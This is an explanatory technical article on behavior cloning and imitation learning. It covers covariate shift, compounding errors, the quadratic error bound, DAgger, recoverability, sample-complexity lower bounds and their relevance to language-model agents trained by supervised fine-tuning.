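# Compounding errors and covariate shift in agents trained by behavior cloning

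## What behavior cloning is, and how a copied policy leaves the demonstrated states

Behavior cloning trains an agent by supervised learning on records of what another agent did. The model learns to predict the action that a competent driver, game player or programmer took in each recorded situation. It is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that uses demonstrations instead of rewards. It is also a common way to turn a language model into an agent. Developers collect transcripts of a stronger model fixing bugs or running terminal commands, then train a smaller model to reproduce them.

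An agent trained by behavior cloning makes some mistakes, and these change the situation in which it has to act next. This weakness was plain from the earliest experiments. A car that drifts toward the edge of the road faces a view that the recorded driver, who kept to the middle, never had. The copied policy is likely to steer worse there, and so to drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Whether this means that agents trained purely by imitation can never do long tasks well, as some people conclude, depends a good deal on what counts as a step and what counts as a mistake.

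### States, policies and demonstrations

At each discrete step, an agent receives a state $s$, which is everything its choice can depend on, and takes an action $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy until the task ends is a rollout, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The number of steps is the horizon, $H$ (older papers write $T$). The policy that produces the demonstrations is the expert, or teacher, and the policy that copies it is the learner, or student. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) allows the expert to be a scripted controller or a trained network instead of a person, since the method needs only a record of what the expert did.

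To clone the expert, one cuts the recorded trajectories into $M$ separate pairs of state and action, shuffles them, and adjusts the learner's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

This is the logarithmic loss, which is large wherever the learner gives a low probability to the action that the expert took. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the two actions. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which, as Santana notes, ignores the correlations between consecutive actions. This does little harm to the arithmetic of training. The problem is that every state $s_j$ in the sum is one that the expert reached.

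### ALVINN

The classic example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Later papers cite its first version as the origin of behavior cloning, although that version did not copy a driver. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the curvature that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The generator could place the simulated camera at many positions on the road, so off-center views took no extra effort to produce. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

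Pomerleau hoped to train the network on real images while a person drove. However, he warned that recordings of good driving would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of steering back to the middle of the road after an error.

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes training a network to steer a van from a recording of a person driving. A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the recording lacks the examples the network will need once it strays, such as a view from half a meter too far left paired with a turn to the right. The more carefully the person drives, the fewer of these examples the recording contains.

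Pomerleau used software to generate the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 meters off its true line. To keep the perspective right, it moved pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the nearest stretch of road, further than those near the top. For each shifted image, Pomerleau altered the driver's steering direction to allow for the extra displacement. The original and its 14 variants then replaced 15 of the 200 images in a training buffer, the ten on which the network already had the lowest error and five others at random. The buffer also kept the network from forgetting how to take curves during a long straight stretch, when the camera produced a stream of near-identical images. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network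 could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

The steering directions for the shifted images came from geometry rather than from a driver, because in road following one can calculate how to correct for a given displacement. Nobody can write down such a rule for a task like debugging a program, so the method can't be used there in the same form.

### Covariate shift

The ALVINN experiments had two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. The network steered badly at a sharp curve when the simulated training roads were straighter than the test road. This was an ordinary mismatch between training and test data, because the curve was there however the network steered, and more curved roads in the training set would have fixed it. The other failure involved off-center views of the road, which the network encountered only because its own earlier steering had moved the van off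 center.

Ordinary supervised learning has no counterpart to this. A classifier that mislabels 1% of photographs will get about ten wrong in a fresh batch of 1,000, and a mistake on the third photograph leaves the fourth exactly as it was. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the difference in terms of distributions over states. Let $d_E$ be the distribution of states that the expert visits, averaged over the steps of the task, and $d_\pi$ the distribution that the learner visits when it acts. For policies that always pick one action in a given state, training drives down the per-step error

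$$\varepsilon = \Pr_{s \sim d_E}\left[\pi(s) \neq \pi_E(s)\right],$$

while success at the task depends on the same probability under $d_\pi$. Covariate shift is the difference between the two distributions ("covariate" being the statistician's word for an input variable). Holding back some of the demonstrations as a test set does not reveal it, since those states come from $d_E$ as well.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the test score is misleading. A car has to learn when to stop for a yellow light. In recordings of human driving, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, because someone who is braking usually keeps braking. A learner that receives its own last action as an input can therefore score very well on held-out recordings by repeating that action. On the road, if the car brakes once by mistake,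 that action becomes its next input, so it brakes again and enters a loop that does not appear in any recording.

More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart can fall, and counted falls per lap. Adding laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were all much alike and contained no examples of recovery. They then let the learner drive, asked the expert for the right steering in the states it reached, and trained on the answers together with the earlier data. With this procedure, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. Both methods used the same kind of linear controller, so the first failed because it lacked data from the right states, not because the controller was incapable of steering.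 In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well ahead of obstacles, so the clone had no example of being pressed against one. It often ended up in that position and stayed there.

The gap was much smaller in a third experiment, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. The input was the image of the current letter plus the learner's guess at the previous one. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier outputs, and the image gave new evidence about each letter even when the previous guess was wrong.

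Compounding error is the growth of total loss with the horizon that occurs because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more harmful. Covariate shift is the usual cause, but it does not always lead to compounding error. A learner may still act well in a state that no demonstration contains if what it learned from the demonstrations generalizes to that state. This could not be expected of a linear controller with image input. Whether it can be expected of a network pretrained on a large part of the internet is an open question, and most of the disagreement about language models depends on the answer.

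### Language-model agents

A language-model agent fits the same scheme once one is clear about its state. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set it out as follows. The agent starts from a prompt $x$, for example a bug report. At turn $t$ it produces an action $a_t$, which may consist of some written reasoning and a call to a tool, such as a command to open a file. The environment executes the call and returns an observation $o_t$. The state is the whole history up to that point:

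$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The rollout ends when the agent issues a finishing action or uses up its allowance of turns.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained model on given outputs. When those outputs are an expert's actions, SFT is behavior cloning. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), on software-engineering agents, and *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) both call it that, and both give the logarithmic loss on the expert's response given the history. The expert is typically another model. Dang and colleagues, for example, train Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, on terminal sessions that the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 generated.

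*Controllable AI* (2026) compares this to teacher forcing, the standard way of training a model to write text, in which the correct earlier words replace the model's own. In SFT, the expert's action likewise replaces the learner's at every turn, so the environment never responds to the learner's actions, and the learner gets no practice correcting its own small deviations.

A language-model agent's mistakes feed back into its input more directly than a driver's do, because they stay there word for word, while a driver's past mistakes survive only in the position of the vehicle. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, point out that the shift can therefore arise in the agent's own reasoning and tool calls as well as in the code it edits. Undoing a bad edit restores the files but not the state, because the transcript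 still contains the edit and its reversal. However, the transcript also gives the agent evidence that something went wrong, which ALVINN lacked because it worked from a single image. Some expert transcripts also contain mistakes and their repair, so they can include examples of recovery that a good driver's demonstration would lack.

### Tokens or turns

A step for such an agent can be defined as one token (a word or fragment of a word) or one complete turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes the widely used token-level formulation: the state is the prompt and all text so far, the action is a single token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. Text from outside, such as a tool's output, arrives in a block between responses. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats a complete turn as one large action, during which the agent has no contact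 with its environment. The choice makes no difference to training by imitation, because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithmic loss on a turn is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

It makes a great difference to $H$. The training set of *OriGent* (2026), a project on agents for hardware engineering, contains 436,576 supervised turns and 256.3 million supervised tokens over 8,444 tasks. That comes to about 52 turns per task, or about 30,000 tokens. Other collections look similar:

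- In *SWE-smith* (2025), a dataset for software engineering, the average trajectory has 58 turns, and the model takes 29 actions in it.
- *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) counts the model's turns in 859,176 trajectories from many kinds of task. About 54% have ten turns or fewer, 44% have between 11 and 100, and under 2% have more.
- The coding trajectories in *TrajLong* (2026) average 82,590 tokens, of which 22.5% carry a training loss and the rest serve as context. That still leaves some 18,600 tokens for the model to imitate.

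The same task can have a horizon in the tens when counted in turns or in the tens of thousands when counted in tokens, so a figure for $H$ means little without its unit. The error rate must use the same unit as the horizon. Suppose an agent departs from the expert on 1% of turns, independently each time. Over 52 turns, it has a 59% chance of never departing. With a 1% rate per token over 30,000 tokens, that chance is effectively zero. A turn in *OriGent* averages close to 590 tokens, so if a single deviant token is enough to make the whole turn count as a departure, 1% per turn corresponds to about one deviant token in 59,000.

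Tokens and turns are both imperfect units for counting steps. The model's output becomes part of its input at the next token, but the environment responds only at the end of a turn. Counting tokens also overstates the number of mistakes that matter. The commands `ls -la` and `ls -al`, for example, differ as text but list the same files. Dang and colleagues use both counts, truncating their training data at a token budget and stating their theory in decisions. Their model with a budget of 12,288 tokens averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction in its successful runs. The 50% time horizon, a common measure of AI capability, uses neither unit. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

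### Pure imitation and its borderline

A pure-imitation agent is trained only to predict recorded behavior, with no reward signal and no expert labels on states it reached itself. Pretraining on human text and SFT on an expert's trajectories both fit this definition. Li and colleagues classify the main training methods by the source of the states, the source of the actions, and the weight each example gets. SFT, the only pure imitation method of the four described here, takes both states and actions from the expert and weights all examples equally. Reinforcement learning takes both from the learner and weights them by how well they turned out. On-policy distillation also uses the learner's own rollouts, but scores them by the probability the teacher assigns to each action. DAgger pairs states that the learner helped to reach with actions from the expert.

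Developers often discard demonstrations that fail a test, which slightly blurs the line between behavior cloning and learning from reward. Lauffer and colleagues drop every trajectory whose final code does not pass all the unit tests, and one of the baselines in *SWE-Prime* (2026) is a model trained on all 32,161 trajectories that resolved their task. A test result is a kind of reward, one bit per trajectory, but here it only selects among things the expert did. The learner's own attempts play no part, so it seems fair to count such an agent as a pure imitator of a somewhat improved expert. Data produced by applying the same filter to the learner's own attempts falls outside the definition of behavior cloning, and Lauffer and colleagues treat it as comparable to reinforcement learning.

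Filtering for trajectories that pass the tests can also leave bad behavior in the training data. Lauffer and colleagues found that on easy problems an agent could get stuck in a loop, reading the same file in pieces over and over, and still pass. They had to add a second filter to remove those trajectories.

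## How small errors can grow with the square of the task length

Until a cloned policy makes its first mistake, it is in states that the expert also visits, where training has made its error rate small. After that mistake, its training error no longer indicates what it will do, so the proof of the quadratic bound assumes the maximum loss at every remaining step. Doubling the task length doubles the chances to make a first mistake and about doubles the number of steps remaining after it, so the total loss can be four times as large.

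### The derivation

Suppose each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running a policy $\pi$ for $H$ steps. The expert always picks the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action in a state drawn from the expert's state distribution at step $t$. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_H$.

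Ross and Bagnell bounded the learner's extra cost, $J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)$. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through their proof line by line. Its logic is as follows:

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same state, and let chance events in the environment turn out the same way for both for as long as they act alike. They then pass through identical states until the learner first departs from the expert.
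2. If the first departure comes at step $i$, the learner is at that moment in a state that the expert has also reached at step $i$. The probability of a first departure at step $i$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_i$.
3. The probability that the learner has departed at some point up to step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \cdots + \varepsilon_t$.
4. If the learner has not departed by step $t$, its cost at that step equals the expert's. If it has, its cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1.

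Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \varepsilon H^2.$$

The third expression reflects that a first mistake at step $i$ can spoil that step and all $H-i$ steps after it. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, about half of the final bound.

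Line 4 is the pessimistic step. The proof doesn't use any information about how the learner behaves after it first departs from the expert's path, so the same bound holds for a policy that fails completely off that path and for one that performs nearly as well off it as on it. The bound is close to the actual loss only for the policy that fails.

### Examples with quadratic growth

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. Sokolov gives an example with three states. The expert moves from the start state to a second state and stays there at no cost. The learner takes the wrong action in the start state with probability $\varepsilon H$ and ends up in a third state, where each step has a cost of 1. The expert never visits the third state, so the demonstrations contain no action for it, and the action the learner chooses there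 keeps it in that state.

With $H = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this learner gets the start state wrong half the time. It is right at the other 49 steps of every demonstration, so it scores 99% on held-out data. Its expected cost is still 25 out of a possible 50, which equals $\varepsilon H^2$.

A path along the edge of a cliff is a more natural case. Here the learner errs with the same small probability at every step, and from the moment of the error each step costs 1. By step $t$ it has fallen with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected cost is

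$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table gives the values for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For comparison, it includes a path across flat ground, where the learner gets back on course after each error, so each error affects only one step.

| Steps ($H$) | Cost on flat ground | Cost on the cliff | Bound (smaller of $\varepsilon H^2$ and $H$) | Chance of at least one error |
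|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the cost on flat ground and multiplies it by 3.9 on the cliff. This quadratic growth ends after about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, here 1,000. By then most runs have ended in a fall, and each added step raises the cost by nearly 1. Because no run can cost more than $H$, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$, up to a constant factor. The cost therefore grows with the square of the task length only when the task is short enough that the learner will probably finish without a mistake.

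Errors can also grow quadratically when no mistake is final. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) on labeling sequences, which Sokolov simplifies to a sequence whose labels are all the same. The learner predicts each label from the one before it. In training it sees the correct previous label and errs with probability $\varepsilon$. At test time it sees its own last prediction, so a wrong label copies itself forward until a second error happens to flip it back. The expected number of wrong labels is

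$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which is close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$ as long as $\varepsilon H$ is small, and approaches half of all labels in a very long sequence. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 4.7 labels in 100 come out wrong, compared with 0.1 if the learner always received the correct previous label.

After a mistake, this learner makes new errors at the same rate as before, but it applies a correct rule to a wrong input. *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), describes a similar game with two buttons, in which the right choice depends on a picture and on the previous press. A player who presses the wrong button once and then keeps applying the correct rule gets every later answer wrong. A coding agent could have much the same problem after writing a false conclusion into its transcript, such as that a certain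 function is never called. This problem was largely absent from the handwriting task because each letter came with its own image.

### Tasks that an agent passes or fails

Whether the bound grows with the square of the task length depends on how loss is counted. A car stuck in a ditch incurs loss at every step, so the total over a run can reach $H$. A coding agent judged only on whether its final program passes the tests incurs loss at most once. If failure has a loss of 1 and success a loss of 0, the learner's extra loss is at most the probability that it departs from the expert at any point in the run. By line 3 of the proof, this trajectory-level error is at most $\varepsilon H$. The bound is therefore the smaller of 1 and $\varepsilon H$, which grows linearly with task length until it levels off at 1.

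The last column of the table gives the failure rate for a pass-or-fail task on which every error is fatal. It roughly doubles, from 9.5% at 100 steps to 18% at 200. In general, the bound is $\varepsilon H$ times the maximum cost of a single run, and the second factor of $H$ appears only when that maximum grows with the length of the task. Dividing the total cost on the cliff by the number of steps also removes a factor of $H$, so the average cost per step roughly doubles too, from 0.049 at 100 steps to 0.094 at 200.

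These two ways of counting require very different error rates. To keep the failure rate at 10% when every error is fatal, an agent can make about one error per 950 steps if the task has 100 steps, and one per 9,500 if it has 1,000. A task ten times as long therefore requires an error rate ten times lower. To keep the *total* cost on the cliff at about 5 over the same increase in length, the error rate would have to fall a hundredfold. When people ask whether language-model agents can do long jobs, most of the tasks they have in mind are closer to pass-or-fail, so the quadratic law overstates the difficulty for them even in the worst case. The linear law is still demanding, and it is far too strict for an agent that can notice a failed command and try another, because it treats every departure from the expert as fatal.

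### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues replaced the worst-case charge for a mistake with a measure of how much one mistake really costs. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then handles every later step. Recoverability is the largest possible difference between a wrong action and the expert's own:

$$\mu = \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\left[\,Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi_E(s))\,\right].$$

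Ross and colleagues call this quantity $u$. A small $\mu$ means that mistakes are easy to undo. If a car swerves and a good driver can bring it back to the middle of the lane in five steps, the swerve adds at most 5 to the total cost, however long the journey is. If the car goes over a cliff, the driver can do nothing, and $\mu$ is about $H$. When the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, $\mu$ is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. Ross and colleagues also note that $\mu$ stays constant as $H$ grows if the expert's behavior quickly removes the influence of earlier states.

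To see what a small $\mu$ gains, imagine a series of hybrid policies. Each lets the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. With $t = 0$ the hybrid is the expert, and with $t = H$ it is the learner, so the learner's extra cost is the sum of the $H$ changes between neighboring hybrids. Two neighbors differ in a single action, taken in a state that the learner itself has reached, and the expert takes over afterwards in both. If the learner picks the expert's action there, the change is zero. Otherwise it is at most $\mu$. Writing $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the learner's average error rate on the states it reaches itself, one gets

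$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le \mu H \varepsilon_\pi.$$

Here $\mu$ replaces one factor of $H$. However, behavior cloning minimizes $\varepsilon$, the error on the expert's states, rather than $\varepsilon_\pi$, the error on the learner's own states. A cloned policy may have a tiny $\varepsilon$ and a huge $\varepsilon_\pi$, as in the three-state example. The expert's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help a learner that has never been shown how to recover.

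### How DAgger keeps the error low on the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper included two methods for reducing $\varepsilon_\pi$. Forward training trains a separate policy for each step of the task, in order, on the states that the earlier policies lead to. A task of 1,000 steps therefore requires 1,000 policies, and the result isn't usable until all of them are trained. The other method, SMILe, starts with the expert in control and gradually mixes in newly trained policies. Its guarantee requires on the order of $H^2 \log H$ rounds, which is several million for the same task, and it produces a random mixture of policies, some worse than others.

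DAgger produces a single policy and needs far fewer rounds. After a first round of ordinary demonstrations, each round adds the actions the expert would choose in the states that the current policy reaches. The expert may also take some of the actions in the early rounds, since a poor policy reaches states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. The final policy is the one with the best validation score.

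It is not obvious that this procedure should settle down, because every change to the policy also changes the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues handled this by treating training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and its loss is the error of $\pi_i$ on the states that $\pi_i$ reaches. A known strategy for such games, called follow-the-leader, is to pick the policy that would have done best on all rounds so far. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, follow-the-leader has *no regret*: over $N$ rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

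Call the loss of that best fixed policy $\varepsilon_N$. At least one of the policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N$ must do no worse than their average, so at least one has an error on its own states close to $\varepsilon_N$. Inserting this into the recoverability bound, with a number of rounds of order $\mu H$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), gives DAgger's guarantee:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + \mu H \varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

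If $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound for behavior cloning is 1,000, the same as failing at every step. With the same error rate and $\mu = 5$, DAgger's bound is 5 plus a constant. This comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because $\varepsilon_N$ covers a wider mixture of states than $\varepsilon$ does, including unusual states that early policies reach, and a small model may be unable to match the expert in all of them. But even an $\varepsilon_N$ ten times as large would raise the 5 only to 50. A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes strong convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, so for them it gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but does not guarantee it.

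On the cliff, DAgger gains nothing, because $\mu$ is of order $H$ and $\mu H \varepsilon_N$ is again of order $\varepsilon_N H^2$. The limitation is real and not just a product of the proof. The additional data that DAgger collects comes from states after a mistake, and at the foot of a cliff the expert has no right action to name. Only fewer first mistakes would help, and these happen in states that ordinary demonstrations already cover. For example, expert labels are valuable after a coding agent breaks a test, which it can still repair, but not after it deletes the only copy of a database.

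### A lower bound for every algorithm

Behavior cloning would never produce the policy in the three-state example, which has error $\varepsilon$ and performs terribly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a single demonstration contains the right action for the start state, so a learner that copies it never reaches the third state and loses nothing. The bound is tight in Ross and Bagnell's sense, which means only that $\varepsilon$ alone cannot guarantee anything better. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how much any algorithm must lose when it has only $N$ demonstrations.

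They studied the tabular setting, where the number of states, $|S|$, is finite and the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in another. Behavior cloning then amounts to a lookup table that copies the expert in every state that occurs in the demonstrations and guesses elsewhere. The expected error rate $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $|S|/N$, since states missing from the demonstrations are likely to be rare. By the Ross-Bagnell bound, the loss is then at most of order $|S|H^2/N$.

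They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For any learner there is some task and some expert on which the expected loss is at least of order

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}.$$

If the task doubles in length, keeping the loss constant requires four times as many demonstrations. The result holds even if the expert is deterministic, and even if the learner uses its $N$ episodes to act in the environment and ask the expert what to do. So in the worst case DAgger is no better than behavior cloning.

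The tasks behind this proof contain an absorbing "bad" state, which gives no reward and which neither the learner nor the expert can leave. Occasionally the learner reaches a state it has no information about, has to guess, and gets stuck in the bad state for the rest of the episode. The proof also assumes that the learner is not given the rules for how its actions change the state. When it is given them, as with a perfect simulator, and the expert is deterministic, MIMIC-MD, an algorithm from the same researchers, reduces the loss to order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$ without further help from the expert.

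Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, removed the inescapable state by requiring that every mistake be recoverable with a loss of at most $\mu$. Under this condition, a learner that can query the expert loses at most about $\mu|S|H/N$, while one that has only recordings can still lose as much as $|S|H^2/N$, even when $\mu$ is as small as 1, because the recordings do not show how to recover. This result is the first proof that interaction with the expert gives an advantage in the tabular setting, and it fits the practical experience that DAgger tends to beat cloning.

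Another result in the 2021 paper is more relevant to language models because it covers a learner that can generalize. Suppose the expert picks its action by a linear rule over $d$ features of the state and the action. If the rule can differ at every step, behavior cloning loses about $dH^2/N$. If the same rule holds throughout, a learner can reduce the loss to about $dH/N$ from recordings alone, because each demonstration provides $H$ examples of that rule instead of one. To do this, the learner has to treat the whole sequence of states as one input and the whole sequence of actions as one label, so that it keeps the trajectory-level error small.

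The tabular lower bound alone is of little use for understanding a language-model agent. The agent's state is its entire transcript, so the number of possible states is enormous and practically no state occurs twice. For any realistic $N$, the formula gives a number far above the maximum loss. A lookup table of transcripts would be useless as an agent, but language models do better because what they learn from one transcript carries over to others. They also apply the same weights at every step, so the shared-rule case is the closer analogy.

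### Three regimes

Compounding errors may persist even with unlimited data. According to Spencer and colleagues, this depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and on how much of the state space the expert visits. They distinguish three regimes, using the example of a drone that learns to fly through a forest.

In the *easy* regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, a condition called realizability. With enough demonstrations, the learner can drive $\varepsilon$, and therefore $\varepsilon H^2$, to zero. The remedy is more data and a sufficiently flexible model.

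The *hard* regime combines misspecification with missing coverage. The learner cannot match the expert exactly, even with unlimited data, and the expert never visits some states. A mistake may take the learner to one of these states, where it has no demonstrations to imitate. Spencer and colleagues hold that a loss of order $\varepsilon H^2$ is then inevitable in the worst case unless the learner can query the expert.

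Between these lies what they call the *Goldilocks* regime. The learner is still misspecified, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner reaches no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most $C\varepsilon$. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives a loss for behavior cloning of at most

$$\min\left(\mu C \varepsilon H,\; \varepsilon H^2\right).$$

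The bound is quadratic for tasks shorter than $\mu C$ steps and linear for longer ones. If the expert makes and then repairs a certain kind of slip a tenth as often as the learner makes it, $C$ is about 10 for those states, and with $\mu = 5$ the bound becomes linear at 50 steps. Demonstrations by a slightly clumsy expert can therefore be more useful than flawless ones, much as Pomerleau suspected. Spencer and colleagues also propose ALICE, a family of algorithms that use a simulator to find which states the learner visits and then give the matching demonstrations more weight. Under suitable assumptions, this removes the factor $C$ without new labels from the expert.

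Spencer and colleagues apply the same scheme to the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. Other researchers had attributed such loops to causal confusion, in which the learner mistakes a symptom of the expert's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues object that the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited demonstrations that covered every situation and a model able to fit them. They argue that the loop comes from limited data or a limited model, and that covariate shift then makes it worse.

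It is hard to say which regime a language-model agent falls into. A model with eight billion parameters probably cannot reproduce a much larger teacher exactly, which would rule out the easy regime in the strict sense. If every distinct transcript counts as a separate state, the teacher's data covers almost none of the student's states, and the agent falls into the hard regime. If transcripts that call for the same response, such as those that end in a failed import, count as the same state, coverage may be quite good. The theory does not determine which way of counting is right, because that depends on how the model generalizes.

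Spencer and colleagues also tested plain behavior cloning on the benchmarks used in recent imitation learning papers, and it did very well. All of these benchmarks were in the easy regime when the learner's model was not artificially limited. Some had served as evidence that newer algorithms overcome compounding errors, but errors compounded too little on them to support that claim. Cloning's good scores are equally weak evidence that it would work well where the learner cannot fully match its expert.

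## Why cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth

The quadratic bound takes the per-step error $\varepsilon$ as given. But a developer starts with a certain number of demonstrations, and $\varepsilon$ depends on how much the agent can learn from them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bounded how far the agent falls short of the expert directly in terms of the number of demonstrations. They proved that on a pass-or-fail task, cloning with the logarithmic loss can come within, say, ten percentage points of the expert's success rate with the same number of demonstrations whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. The theorem has conditions, some of them strict, but it doesn't require mistakes to be recoverable, so it holds even for the path along the cliff.

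### Each demonstration as one example

Training cuts the demonstrations into separate steps and shuffles them. With the logarithmic loss, however, the outcome is the same as if each whole trajectory were a single training example. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = P(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

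The factors $P$ describe the environment and are the same for every policy, so in the logarithm of the product, only the terms $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ depend on the policy. The negative sum of these terms is the logarithmic loss on that trajectory. The policy with the lowest total loss therefore gives the recorded demonstrations the highest probability, which makes its distribution over whole trajectories the maximum-likelihood estimate. The learner can find this policy without knowing $P$.

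Foster and colleagues measure how far the learner's trajectories are from the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance. To compute it, one takes the square root of each trajectory's probability under the two policies, squares the difference between the roots, and adds up the results over all possible trajectories:

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q}) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

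The squared distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. (Some papers halve it, including *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* by Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026.) Suppose the environment is deterministic and the expert always produces the same trajectory, while the learner produces it 90% of the time. The squared distance is then $2 - 2\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.103, which is close to the 10% chance that the learner departs from the expert.

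Long-standing results on maximum likelihood show that this distance shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. These results do not depend on the length of a trajectory, because each whole trajectory counts as one draw from a distribution.

### The bound

For an expert that always picks the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

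$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

- $J$ is now the expected total reward of a policy rather than its cost, so the left side is the amount by which the learner $\hat\pi$ falls short of the expert $\pi_E$.
- $R$ is the highest total reward that a single run can bring. The lowest is 0.
- $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ is their number. The logarithm is the natural one.
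- $n$ is the number of demonstrations, each a complete and independent run of the expert.
- $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the demonstrations happen to be unrepresentative and the bound fails.

For a pass-or-fail task ($R = 1$) with a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm of 40 million is about 17.5, so the bound is about $140/n$. About 1,400 demonstrations reduce it to 0.1, and the calculation does not involve $H$. Increasing the number of candidates to a trillion raises the number of demonstrations needed to only about 2,500.

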